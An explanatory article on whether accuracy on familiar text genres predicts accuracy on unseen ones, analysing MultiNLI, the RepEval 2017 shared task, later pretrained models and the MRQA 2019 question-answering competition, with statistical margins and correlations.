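# Does accuracy on a language understanding benchmark predict accuracy on unseen genres of text?

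## The question and the data it is tested on

A natural language understanding (NLU) benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples that researchers use to score how well a computer model interprets text. The score is usually accuracy, the share of the model's answers that match the labels. In most benchmarks, the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. If a model is trained and tested on travel guides and telephone transcripts, its accuracy does not measure how well it would interpret a novel or a fundraising letter.

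Experiments can settle whether accuracy on familiar sources predicts accuracy on new ones, at least for particular tasks and kinds of text. Much of the evidence concerns MultiNLI, a corpus that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Half of its test data comes from genres that are not in its training data.

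### What a score on familiar sources measures

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a task from a benchmark. A task is a language skill with a fixed form of input and output, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark applies the task to a domain of text and supplies a dataset and a metric. Their example, Cosmos, measures accuracy on questions about English personal narratives. They concede that no general method can prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

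Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability behind it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models in *Measuring what Matters* and describe how the choice of test items can weaken construct validity. The AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict the model's performance on larger numbers.

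Bowman and Dahl argue that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should bring a similar improvement on any other reasonable test data for the same task and language domain. Because this standard applies only within a language domain, a benchmark could fully meet it without predicting performance on a new genre.

Test data usually has the same restriction, because researchers collect one dataset and split it at random, so the training and test parts follow the same distribution. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades this was the ordinary test of whether a language model generalises. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) call the guarantee narrow because a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from the training distribution.

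A random split can also overstate what a model has learned. Linzen (2020) explains in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that any correlation in the training part will hold approximately in the test part, so a model that picks it up gains accuracy even if the correlation has nothing to do with the task. Some correlations come from the source text. Guidebooks seldom criticize the towns they describe, for instance, so a model might learn to assume that praise for a town is accurate. Others come from the people who wrote the examples, such as a habit of inserting "not" to produce a contradiction. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) add in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* that a small group of writers often produces most of a dataset, so their personal phrasing can appear in both parts. Testing on new source text removes the help a model got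 from the guidebooks, but not necessarily the help it got from the writers' habits.

### Natural language inference

The task in MultiNLI is natural language inference (NLI), which older work calls recognising textual entailment. A model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. The pairs below come from *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017), which describes a competition on the corpus.

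| Label | Genre | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Fiction | He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent. | He saw Jon was asleep. |
| Neutral | Slate magazine | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. |
| Contradiction | Face-to-face conversation | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. |

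These are ordinary readers' judgements. One of the four people who checked the vegetarian pair chose entailment, and one of the four who checked the girlfriend pair chose neutral. Some pairs have no right answer until someone chooses a convention. Williams and colleagues repeat an example from the makers of an earlier corpus, in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same boat, but the pair is neutral if they may be about different boats.

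NLI is attractive as a benchmark because it isolates understanding. Translation and dialogue also require a system to produce text, so a poor result could reflect trouble with producing text rather than with understanding it. An NLI system only chooses among three labels, but to choose well it has to handle negation, quantity, tense, belief and ambiguous wording.

### The construction of MultiNLI

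Williams and colleagues took their premises from ten sources meant to cover the range of modern American English. They drew nine from the Open American National Corpus, a freely available collection of speech and writing, and compiled the tenth, fiction, themselves. Each source counts as one genre, and only five of the ten genres have training data.

| Genre | Source | Training pairs | Mean premise length (words) |
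|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Novels and stories, 1912–2010 | 77,348 | 14.4 |
| Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases from public websites | 77,350 | 24.4 |
| Slate | Magazine articles on popular culture, 1996–2000 | 77,306 | 21.4 |
| Telephone | Transcripts of two-sided calls, 1990–1991 | 83,348 | 25.9 |
| Travel | Berlitz guides, early 2000s | 77,350 | 24.9 |
| 9/11 | Report of the US commission on the September 11 attacks, 2004 | 0 | 20.6 |
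| Face-to-face | Transcripts of conversations in person, early 2000s | 0 | 18.1 |
| Letters | Philanthropic fundraising letters, late 1990s to early 2000s | 0 | 20.0 |
| OUP | Five Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | 0 | 25.7 |
| Verbatim | Short pieces on linguistics for non-specialists, 1990–1996 | 0 | 28.3 |

The training set has 392,702 pairs from five genres. Those five genres and five others each have 2,000 development pairs for tuning and 2,000 test pairs. No premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. The 10,000 test pairs from the training genres form the matched test set, and the 10,000 from the other genres form the mismatched test set. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on the matched set, out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on the mismatched set, and the gap is in-domain accuracy minus out-of-domain accuracy.

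For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The three labels were therefore equally common. For the test and development sets, four more workers then labelled each pair without seeing the original label, and the majority label among the five became the official one. About 1.8% of pairs had no majority, and standard evaluations leave them out.

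Workers saw five slightly different versions of the instructions. One covered the written non-fiction genres (Slate, Government, Travel, OUP and Verbatim), and another covered both kinds of conversation. Fiction, Letters and the 9/11 report each had their own. So for three of the five unseen genres, workers followed instructions that were also used to collect training data. However, the sample sentences shown with the instructions varied by genre, and each genre had a separate crowdsourcing job, according to the task page of RepEval (2017), the workshop that hosted the competition.

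The writers hardly changed either. Williams and colleagues report 387 contributors. Geva and colleagues count 380 who wrote the 402,517 pairs in the training and matched development data, one of whom wrote almost a tenth of them. If the two counts refer to the same pool, at most seven people wrote only for the unseen genres. The counts do not show how many mismatched pairs each person wrote, but the hypotheses in the unseen genres were probably written by people who also wrote training examples. The mismatched data has different premises, but its hypotheses were written in almost the same way as those in the matched data.

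How much the premises differ between the training and mismatched genres is also debatable. Williams and colleagues describe the mismatched examples as not closely resembling anything in training. That seems fair for fundraising letters, but less so for face-to-face conversations or Verbatim, since the training set includes telephone conversations and Slate. MultiNLI also excludes sources too difficult for untrained workers, which limits how far results on these ten genres extend to texts such as court judgments or medical notes. Its genres are defined by source, so topic varies with genre. The OUP premises, for example, differ from the Slate premises in subject as well as style. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024) observes that language researchers commonly use "domain" for genre, topic, or a blend of them.

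### Three claims that come apart

"The model generalises to new genres" can mean at least three things. The first is that the gap between the model's in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy is small. The second is that the better of two models in-domain is also the better one out-of-domain or, in a stronger form, that a model's in-domain accuracy predicts its out-of-domain accuracy. The third is that the model's internal encoding of a sentence does not depend on genre.

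Invented numbers show that the claim about the gap and the claim about prediction are independent.

| Model | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| C | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| E | 81 | 79 | 2 |
| F | 82 | 80 | 2 |

Models A, B and C are all much less accurate on unfamiliar text, but their scores lie exactly on a straight line, with a correlation of 1. Out-of-domain accuracy is 1.2 times in-domain accuracy, minus 24 percentage points. If a fourth model on this line scored 85% in-domain, we could predict that it would score 78% out-of-domain.

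Models D, E and F show the opposite pattern. None loses more than two points, which should reassure a user who wants to know whether the model will still work on a new genre. But in-domain accuracy doesn't help the user choose among them, because its correlation with out-of-domain accuracy is zero. The in-domain scores deviate from their mean by −1, 0 and +1, and the out-of-domain scores by +1/3, −2/3 and +1/3, so the products of the paired deviations sum to zero.

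Two measurements can correlate strongly without agreeing, as Bland and Altman (1986) showed in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow some straight line, but two instruments agree only if they give the same readings. In their data, two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out had a correlation of 0.94, yet individual readings differed by as much as 80 litres per minute. Correlation also depends on the spread of the sample. When they split the same readings at 500 litres per minute, the correlation fell to 0.88 in the lower group and 0.90 in the upper group.

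The point about spread matters for benchmarks because competing models often score within a few points of one another, and chance can obscure such small differences. An accuracy near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points either way on 10,000 test pairs, and about 1.8 points on the 2,000 pairs of a single genre. A weak correlation among a handful of similar models may therefore reflect little more than their similarity.

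Theory offers some help with the gap and none with the ranking. Writing acc for accuracy, f for a model, D for the training distribution and D′ for the new one, Miller and colleagues give the usual form of the guarantee:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

The term d is a distance between the two distributions. One common choice, total variation distance, ranges from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when one can almost always tell from a single example which distribution it came from. Telephone transcripts and guidebooks are about that easy to tell apart, so the formula allows almost any accuracy gap between them.

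The most ambitious claim is about internal encodings. Nangia and colleagues inferred "reasonably domain-independent representations" from nearly equal matched and mismatched accuracies. In a weak sense, this means that the encoding serves the task equally well in every genre. Ganin and Ustinova (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, aim for a stricter sense, in which the features are useful for the task but do not reveal whether a sentence comes from the training or the test domain. An encoder that represents telephone and guidebook sentences very differently could still support equally good answers on both, which would satisfy the weak sense but not the strict one. Hiding the genre is not enough, since an encoder that turned every sentence into the same list of numbers would hide it perfectly and be useless for the task. Equal scores could also come from a cue in the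 hypotheses that works in every genre, because accuracy measures only the answers.

### Genre shift and dataset shift

An accuracy gap can mean different things, depending on what changed between the training and test data. Hupkes and colleagues write the distribution of a labelled dataset as a product, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where x is the input and y the label. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from input to label stays the same. In label shift, the rule changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. In full shift, both change.

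A genre shift changes the source text but keeps the task and the method of collecting labels, so it is close to a pure covariate shift. The shift in MultiNLI is close to this. Individual labels matched the official label 87.1% to 89.9% of the time in the seen genres and 87.3% to 90.1% of the time in the unseen genres. Williams and colleagues conclude that the workers shared one definition of the task and applied it consistently.

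"Dataset shift" is a looser term. In machine learning it generally covers any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, which includes genre shift. *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning* (2010) defines it this way. The term is more useful when reserved for a move to another dataset whose examples were produced differently, with other writers, instructions or labelling conventions. In the example of the two boats, if one dataset is labelled on the assumption that there is a single boat and another is not, a model trained on the first will lose points on the second even if it interprets every word correctly.

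The boundary is not sharp. The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), the model for MultiNLI, takes its premises from image captions, and Williams and colleagues suggest that users may treat it as an eleventh genre. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that the instructions for the two corpora were very similar and assumes that the labels mean the same thing in both. Yet SNLI used a different crowdsourcing platform, and its instructions relied on the concreteness of pictures to settle cases like the boats. A fall in accuracy between SNLI and MultiNLI could therefore come from the change of text, the change of writers and wording, or both. When accuracy falls between the matched and mismatched halves of MultiNLI, the source text is the most likely cause.

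## The RepEval 2017 competition: nearly equal accuracy on seen and unseen genres

The claim that models had learned "reasonably domain-independent representations" comes from a shared task, a competition in which research teams submit systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on hidden data. Nangia and colleagues released the MultiNLI training and development data on March 24, 2017 and the unlabelled test pairs on June 1, and closed the evaluation two weeks later. Five teams took part, and their systems were about as accurate on the unseen genres as on the training genres.

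### Rules

The organisers wanted to compare ways of representing a sentence, so they admitted only sentence encoders. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, before comparing the premise with the hypothesis. This ruled out attention between the two sentences, in which a model matches the words of one with the most relevant words of the other. Nangia and colleagues argued that models with such attention differ mostly in how they align the two sentences, and much less in how they extract the meaning of each. The restriction makes the task harder, since an encoder has to compress a long premise without knowing which part the hypothesis will be about.

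Other rules allowed teams some exposure to the unseen genres. Teams could not train on the development sets, half of which came from unseen genres, but they could use them to choose models and settings. They could also use any publicly available outside data, including raw text from the Open American National Corpus, the source of nine of the ten genres. Systems had to judge each pair separately, so they could not exploit the fact that the three pairs written for one premise usually have different labels.

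During the two-week evaluation, each team could submit twice a day and see its accuracy on a random quarter of the test data. The final scores came from the other three quarters, on which teams received no feedback. The organisers scored each team's two best systems.

### Systems

All five teams used bidirectional LSTMs, or BiLSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. Learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps, how much of the new word it adds and how much it outputs. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their states, so the state at each word reflects the words on both sides. Pooling then reduces these states to a single vector, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest value in each position. A small classifier predicts a label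 from the two sentences' vectors, often together with their difference and product.

The teams made modest changes to this design. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference*, 2017) stacked three BiLSTMs and weighted each word by the strength of the gates. Nie and Bansal (*Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference*, 2017) also stacked three, and fed each layer the outputs of all the layers below it. Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (*Refining Raw Sentence Representations for Textual Entailment Recognition via Attention*, 2017) used one layer and a learned weighting of the words in each sentence. Yang, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (*Character-level Intra Attention Network for Natural Language Inference*, 2017) computed word vectors from each word's letters. The fifth team, from the University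 of Malta, added grammatical information to its word vectors. Its paper is in the workshop's proceedings, *The 2nd Workshop on Evaluating Vector-Space Representations for NLP* (2017).

### Results

The table gives final accuracies in per cent. An ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a model, each trained from a different random starting point.

| Entry | Matched | Mismatched | Gap |
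|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ensemble of five | 74.9 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| Nie and Bansal | 74.5 | 73.5 | 1.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, single model | 73.5 | 73.6 | −0.1 |
| Balazs and colleagues, ensemble of four | 72.2 | 72.8 | −0.6 |
| Balazs and colleagues, single model | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| University of Malta | 70.7 | 70.8 | −0.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 67.9 | 68.2 | −0.3 |
| Organisers' BiLSTM baseline | 67.0 | 67.6 | −0.6 |

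Five of the eight entries did slightly better on the unseen genres. Only Nie and Bansal's entry did worse, not counting the single model of Balazs and colleagues, whose scores of 72.057% on seen genres and 72.055% on unseen genres differ by less than one test pair.

The entries also ranked almost the same in both columns. Nie and Bansal's model and Chen and colleagues' single model change places, but they differ by only 0.1 points on the mismatched set. The correlation between the columns is 0.99, or 0.95 without the two weakest entries.

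Tuning on the unseen genres does not explain why accuracy was nearly equal on seen and unseen genres. Chen and colleagues and Balazs and colleagues chose their models using only the matched development set, which covers the seen genres. Nie and Bansal used both development sets, yet theirs was the only one of the three entries that was less accurate on the unseen genres.

### How large a gap the competition could have missed

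The final scores rest on about 7,350 matched and 7,385 mismatched pairs. These figures are three quarters of the 9,796 and 9,847 scored test pairs that Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, list for the two sets. The matched and mismatched sets contain different pairs, so the chance errors of the two accuracies add up. With accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ pairs, the standard error of the gap is

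√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For Nie and Bansal, the standard error of the gap is √(0.745 × 0.255/7,350 + 0.735 × 0.265/7,385), or 0.72 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 1.4 points, so their true gap could plausibly lie between −0.4 and 2.4 points. If there were no true gap, chance would produce a difference of at least one point, in either direction, about one time in six. The other entries all have smaller gaps, with margins of 1.4 or 1.5 points, so no gap in the table is distinguishable from zero.

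That does not show that there was no gap. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect, and Card and colleagues describe 80% as the usual minimum. Reaching 80% power here would require a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, or 2 points. A true gap of one point would have produced a significant result only about 28% of the time. The competition could therefore easily have missed a one-point loss, but it would probably have detected a loss of three or four points.

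The mean gap across the eight entries is −0.1 points, but averaging does little to cancel out chance differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions, because every system answered the same ones. If the mismatched pairs happened to be slightly easy, they were probably easy for all eight systems.

The calculation also treats every pair as an independent draw, although up to three pairs can share a premise. A system that misreads a premise may get all three wrong, which would make the true margin somewhat wider. The margin applies only to new pairs from the same ten genres. For estimating accuracy on other unseen genres, the relevant sample size is five, the number of unseen genres tested.

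Gaps this small can change sign from one portion of the data to another. Nie and Bansal's encoder scored 74.2% on seen (matched) genres and 74.7% on unseen (mismatched) genres in the development sets, but 74.6% and 73.6% in the full test sets. The organisers' baseline did 0.6 points better on unseen genres in the competition, but 0.4 points worse in the full-test scores that Williams and colleagues report (67.5% seen, 67.1% unseen).

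Accuracy also varies between training runs. Balazs and colleagues trained each version of their model ten times and report 95% intervals of ±0.6 to ±1.2 points for matched development accuracy. The order of the top three entries should therefore carry little weight. This variation matters less for the gap between seen and unseen genres, since a lucky run is likely to raise both scores.

### The analysis by linguistic phenomenon

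A model could have nearly equal overall accuracy on seen and unseen genres but still differ between them on particular features of language. For example, it might handle negation well in travel guides and badly in fundraising letters, and make up the difference on other pairs. To look for such patterns, Nangia and colleagues tagged 1,000 development pairs for 13 features, some by hand and some by keyword search. They computed accuracy on the pairs with each tag for the baseline and for the three teams that had submitted their answer for each pair. The table shows seven of the tags, with matched accuracy before the slash and mismatched accuracy after it.

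| Tag | Share of pairs (%) | Baseline accuracy (%) | Chen and colleagues' single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb (*can*, *must*) | 29 / 25 | 66 / 67 | 75 / 76 |
| Negation | 26 / 21 | 71 / 69 | 75 / 72 |
| Quantifier (*many*, *none*) | 25 / 28 | 64 / 70 | 74 / 77 |
| Long sentence | 20 / 20 | 50 / 55 | 67 / 67 |
| Belief verb (*know*, *doubt*) | 13 / 12 | 74 / 73 | 73 / 74 |
| Conditional | 5 / 5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
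| Reasoning about quantity or time | 3 / 8 | 50 / 46 | 33 / 46 |

The organisers concluded that none of the reasonably frequent tags was dramatically harder or easier for the submitted models than the corpus as a whole. On these tags, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' single model differed by at most three points between the two halves.

The sample is too small to support much more than that. If the 1,000 pairs were split evenly, each half had 500, and a tag on 3% of them covered about 15 pairs. One answer changes the accuracy on such a tag by almost seven points, and the 95% margin of error is more than 20 points either way. Even for modal verbs, the most common tag in the matched half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 10 points.

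The perfect scores on conditionals are hard to believe, because a model that is right about two thirds of the time would almost never answer 25 pairs in a row correctly, let alone do it in both halves. Williams and colleagues ran a similar analysis on the whole development set, using keywords and automatic parsing. About 3,000 pairs (15%) contained "if", and their BiLSTM scored 68% on them, compared with 67% overall. Across all their tags, average accuracy stayed within about three points of the overall figure. This is much better evidence that no single construction determined the results, but they did not split the scores into seen and unseen genres.

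The published table also contains an error. The columns for Yang and colleagues and for Balazs and colleagues are identical in all 26 rows, although the two systems differ by about four points in overall accuracy. The version in the RepEval 2017 proceedings has the same duplication. Yang and colleagues' own paper reports 48% on matched conditionals and 62% on mismatched ones, whereas the organisers' column for their system has 100% and 80%. The baseline figures in the two papers are almost identical, so both papers seem to have used the same tagged pairs. The organisers probably entered the figures for Balazs and colleagues twice.

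The mistake undermines the organisers' observation that the three systems with attention inside each sentence did relatively well on negation, but not their observation that these systems did relatively well on long sentences. By their own figures, Yang and colleagues beat the baseline on long sentences by 18 points in the matched half and 8 in the mismatched half. On negation they tied with it in one half and led by a single point in the other.

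### From equal scores to general representations

The small gaps surprised Nangia and colleagues. They inferred that the systems were "not tightly adapted to any particular style of language" and had probably found fairly general ways to represent meaning. Their nearest-neighbour analysis suggests that the vectors still carry some trace of genre, and they did not claim otherwise.

Equal scores are not enough to support even the weaker claim. One baseline from Williams and colleagues represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same representation. It scored 64.8% on the matched test set and 64.5% on the mismatched one. By the organisers' reasoning, this model also has a reasonably domain-independent representation of sentence meaning, though it cannot represent who did what to whom. A program that always gives the most common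 label scores 36.5% on the matched set and 35.6% on the mismatched one. That gap is larger than almost any competition entry's, and it arises because the label proportions differ slightly between the two sets.

Pretrained word vectors do not seem to explain the small gap between seen and unseen genres. Most of the systems started from GloVe, word vectors computed from 840 billion words and other tokens of text, so they had already encountered most of the vocabulary of the unseen genres. If that were why the gap was small, removing GloVe should reduce accuracy more on the unseen genres. When Chen and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 7.9 points on the matched set and 7.6 on the mismatched set. Yang and colleagues report using no pretrained word vectors, and their system's accuracy did not drop on the unseen genres either.

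The competition results also do not rule out that the systems relied on cues in the hypotheses, since much the same people wrote the hypotheses for the seen and unseen genres. Later stress tests of the same systems provide more direct evidence on this.

The systems were also similar. All five teams entered variations on one architecture, trained on MultiNLI with or without SNLI, and scored within eight points of each other. The results are therefore evidence only about BiLSTM encoders of 2017 on these ten genres. It was still unknown whether a different kind of model, or a much more accurate one, would also show no gap.

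### The forecast of a growing gap

The organisers, Nangia and colleagues, wrote that a disparity between seen and unseen genres might appear as systems improve and "fit the training data more closely". Williams and colleagues made the same prediction more firmly. The idea is that a weak model learns only broad patterns, which hold in any genre, while a stronger one can also learn patterns specific to the five training genres, which don't help elsewhere.

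Chen and colleagues also trained ESIM, which the competition rules excluded because it uses attention between the two sentences. Williams and colleagues had earlier obtained 72.3% on seen genres and 72.1% on unseen genres with the same design. Chen and colleagues reached 76.8% and 75.8%. The gap grew from 0.2 to 1.0 points, but both gaps are within the margin of error.

Much stronger models soon followed. Google researchers released BERT in 2018. It is first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled examples of one task. Its successors XLNet and RoBERTa use the same approach. All three appear on the leaderboard of GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks that includes MultiNLI and its full test sets. The scores below come from the original papers where possible, and the margins are calculated with the formula above.

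| Model | Matched | Mismatched | Gap | 95% margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors, 2017 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Williams and colleagues |
| Stacked BiLSTM, 2017 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Nie and Bansal |
| Best result before OpenAI's GPT, as listed in the BERT paper | 80.6 | 80.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | *BERT* |
| BERT Base, 2018 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | *BERT* |
| BERT Large, 2018 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | *BERT* |
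| XLNet, 2019 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | *RoBERTa* |
| RoBERTa ensemble, 2019 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | *RoBERTa* |
| Best leaderboard scores, May 2020 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Card and colleagues |

Between the first row and the last, the matched error rate falls from 35% to 8%. The gap stays between 0.3 and 1.2 points and shows no upward trend. Only the smaller of the two models in *BERT* (2018) has a gap larger than its margin, and one such result among eight rows is weak evidence. The larger BERT is more accurate and has a smaller gap, which is the opposite of what the forecast implies.

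The gap is positive in every row, but all these models were tested on the same questions, and the gap nearly disappears on the development sets. There, BERT Large scored 86.3% on seen genres and 86.2% on unseen genres, according to *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019). A single RoBERTa model scored 90.2% on both in *RoBERTa* (2019), and Nie and Bansal's encoder, as noted above, did better on the unseen genres. All three scored lower on unseen genres in the test sets, so part of the test gap probably comes from which pairs happened to land in which set.

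The forecast has some support if the gap is compared with a model's total errors, because half a point matters more when a model makes few errors. The sum of word vectors made about 1% more errors on the unseen genres than on the seen ones, BERT Base 8% more, and the RoBERTa ensemble 7% more. For the best leaderboard scores of May 2020, the figure is 4%. But only the BERT Base difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the differences do not keep rising after 2018.

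The reason the forecast failed is less clear. Williams and colleagues expected models that fit the five training genres better to have trouble with unseen ones. BERT and its successors do fit the training genres better, but they were also pretrained on far more text of other kinds than the 2017 encoders were. That pretraining may have offset a loss that the closer fit would otherwise have caused. Separating the two effects would require comparing models that are equally accurate on the training genres but were pretrained on different text, and leaderboard scores do not provide that comparison.

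For newer encoders the question is often impossible to check, because many papers no longer report accuracy on both seen (matched) and unseen (mismatched) genres. *MaBERT* (2026) does, with a mean and standard deviation over five runs for each. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) uses only the matched half, and *UltraBERT* (2026) gives a single MultiNLI figure for each model it compares. One of these models is Ettin, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Its developers reported 91.3%, while *UltraBERT* reports 90.9% from its own evaluation. This difference of 0.4 percentage points is as large as XLNet's gap between seen and unseen genres.

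## Other competitions that scored systems on unseen sources

The small gap at RepEval is unusual. Four other shared tasks, held between 2005 and 2025, also tested systems on sources absent from the training data. In most of their tests, scores fell by 5 to 14 points on average. In three of the four tasks, though, the systems that did best on familiar sources usually did best on unfamiliar ones too.

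### MRQA 2019: reading comprehension

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in extractive question answering, where a system is given a question and a passage and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer the question. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the chosen words that are in the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the system chose). If the correct answer is "President Barack Obama" and a system picks "Barack Obama", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 80 out of 100.

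The organisers converted 18 existing datasets to this format. Teams could train on question-answering data from only six of them, which had about 517,000 training questions in total. SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions use Wikipedia passages, NewsQA uses CNN articles, and TriviaQA and SearchQA use text from web searches. The organisers kept the other twelve datasets for testing. They gave teams some development questions from six of these and did not tell them what the other six were.

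Ten teams submitted systems. The organisers published scores for nine of them and for two baselines of their own.

| System | Built on | In-domain F1 | Out-of-domain F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 | 11.6 |
| Delphi (Apple) | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 | 11.5 |
| FT_XLNet | XLNet | 82.9 | 70.5 | 12.4 |
| HLTC | XLNet | 81.0 | 69.0 | 12.0 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | BERT | 79.4 | 66.3 | 13.1 |
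| CLER | BERT Large | 80.2 | 66.1 | 14.1 |
| Adv. Train | BERT Large | 76.8 | 62.2 | 14.6 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT Large | 76.3 | 61.8 | 14.5 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune | BERT | 74.2 | 60.3 | 13.9 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT Base | 74.7 | 58.5 | 16.2 |
| HierAtt | BERT Base | 71.1 | 56.1 | 15.0 |

Every system lost more than 11 points, yet the two columns have a correlation of 0.99. Only three pairs of neighbours change places, and none of these pairs differs by more than 0.8 points in-domain. The best-fitting line is

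out-of-domain F1 ≈ 1.31 × in-domain F1 − 38.1

and no system is more than 1.5 points away from it.

A slope above 1 means that better systems lose fewer points out-of-domain. Each additional point in-domain went with about 1.3 points out-of-domain, so the gap between the two scores shrank by about 0.3 points. D-Net beat HierAtt by 13.0 points on the familiar datasets and by 16.4 on the unfamiliar ones. In points, this is the opposite of what the RepEval organisers had forecast. But D-Net's errors increased more in relative terms. If the distance from 100 serves as a rough error rate, D-Net's rises by 73% out-of-domain and HierAtt's by 52%.

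The in-domain scores come from development data, because the organisers kept no hidden test questions for the six training datasets. Teams could tune their systems on these questions, so the scores may be slightly too high. On the six held-out datasets with both development and test scores, the four best entries scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher on the development questions, while the two baselines scored about the same on both. Lowering the in-domain scores by that much would make the slope slightly steeper and hardly change the correlation.

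The correlation is so high partly because most of the variation between systems came from the choice of pretrained model. Fisch and colleagues note that replacing BERT with XLNet greatly improved scores both in-domain and out-of-domain. Other improvements transferred less well to unseen datasets. For example, the Delphi team added training examples in which the passage doesn't contain the answer. This raised F1 by up to 4 points on the training datasets but by at most 1.5 on the six held-out datasets with development questions.

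The pattern also weakened when researchers compared more varied models. In *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) trained nine later systems on the same six datasets and tested them on six of the held-out ones. Some were extractive, like those in the competition, and others were generative, writing out an answer word by word. When every model could read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), an extractive system built on RoBERTa scored 77.9 in-domain and 63.7 out-of-domain. A generative one built on BART, another pretrained model, scored 0.2 points higher in-domain (78.1) but 6.3 points lower out-of-domain (57.4).

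Across all nine systems, the correlation was only 0.28. It rose to 0.58 when each model was given the longest input it could handle, which made the most difference to systems built on T5, another pretrained model. The nine in-domain scores span only about three or four points, compared with thirteen in the competition, so a low correlation is less surprising here. But two systems with the same in-domain score differed by six points out of domain, much more than any system deviated from the line in 2019.

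### Why the MRQA gap is not a genre gap

MRQA's held-out datasets differ from its training datasets not only in source text but also in who wrote the questions, whether the writers had seen the passage, and how much reasoning the questions require. MRQA therefore combines genre shift with dataset shift. The table shows F1 on each held-out dataset for the BERT Large baseline and the winner. An asterisk marks the six datasets that the organisers hid completely.

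| Dataset | Text | Questions | BERT Large | D-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Biomedical abstracts | Experts | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | Crowd workers, on quantities | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | Crowd workers who read another summary | 55.1 | 66.6 |
| RACE | English exams in China | Exam writers | 41.4 | 53.5 |
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia | Templates | 84.7 | 89.0 |
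| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | Experts | 53.2 | 67.6 |
| BioProcess* | Biology textbook | Experts | 63.6 | 75.6 |
| ComplexWebQ* | Web snippets | Crowd workers rewording formal queries | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| MCTest* | Children's stories | Crowd workers | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| QAMR* | Wikipedia | Crowd workers | 67.4 | 76.1 |
| QAST* | Lecture transcripts | English speakers, on names | 80.8 | 88.8 |
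| TREC* | Wikipedia | Factual questions from older competitions | 53.6 | 66.8 |

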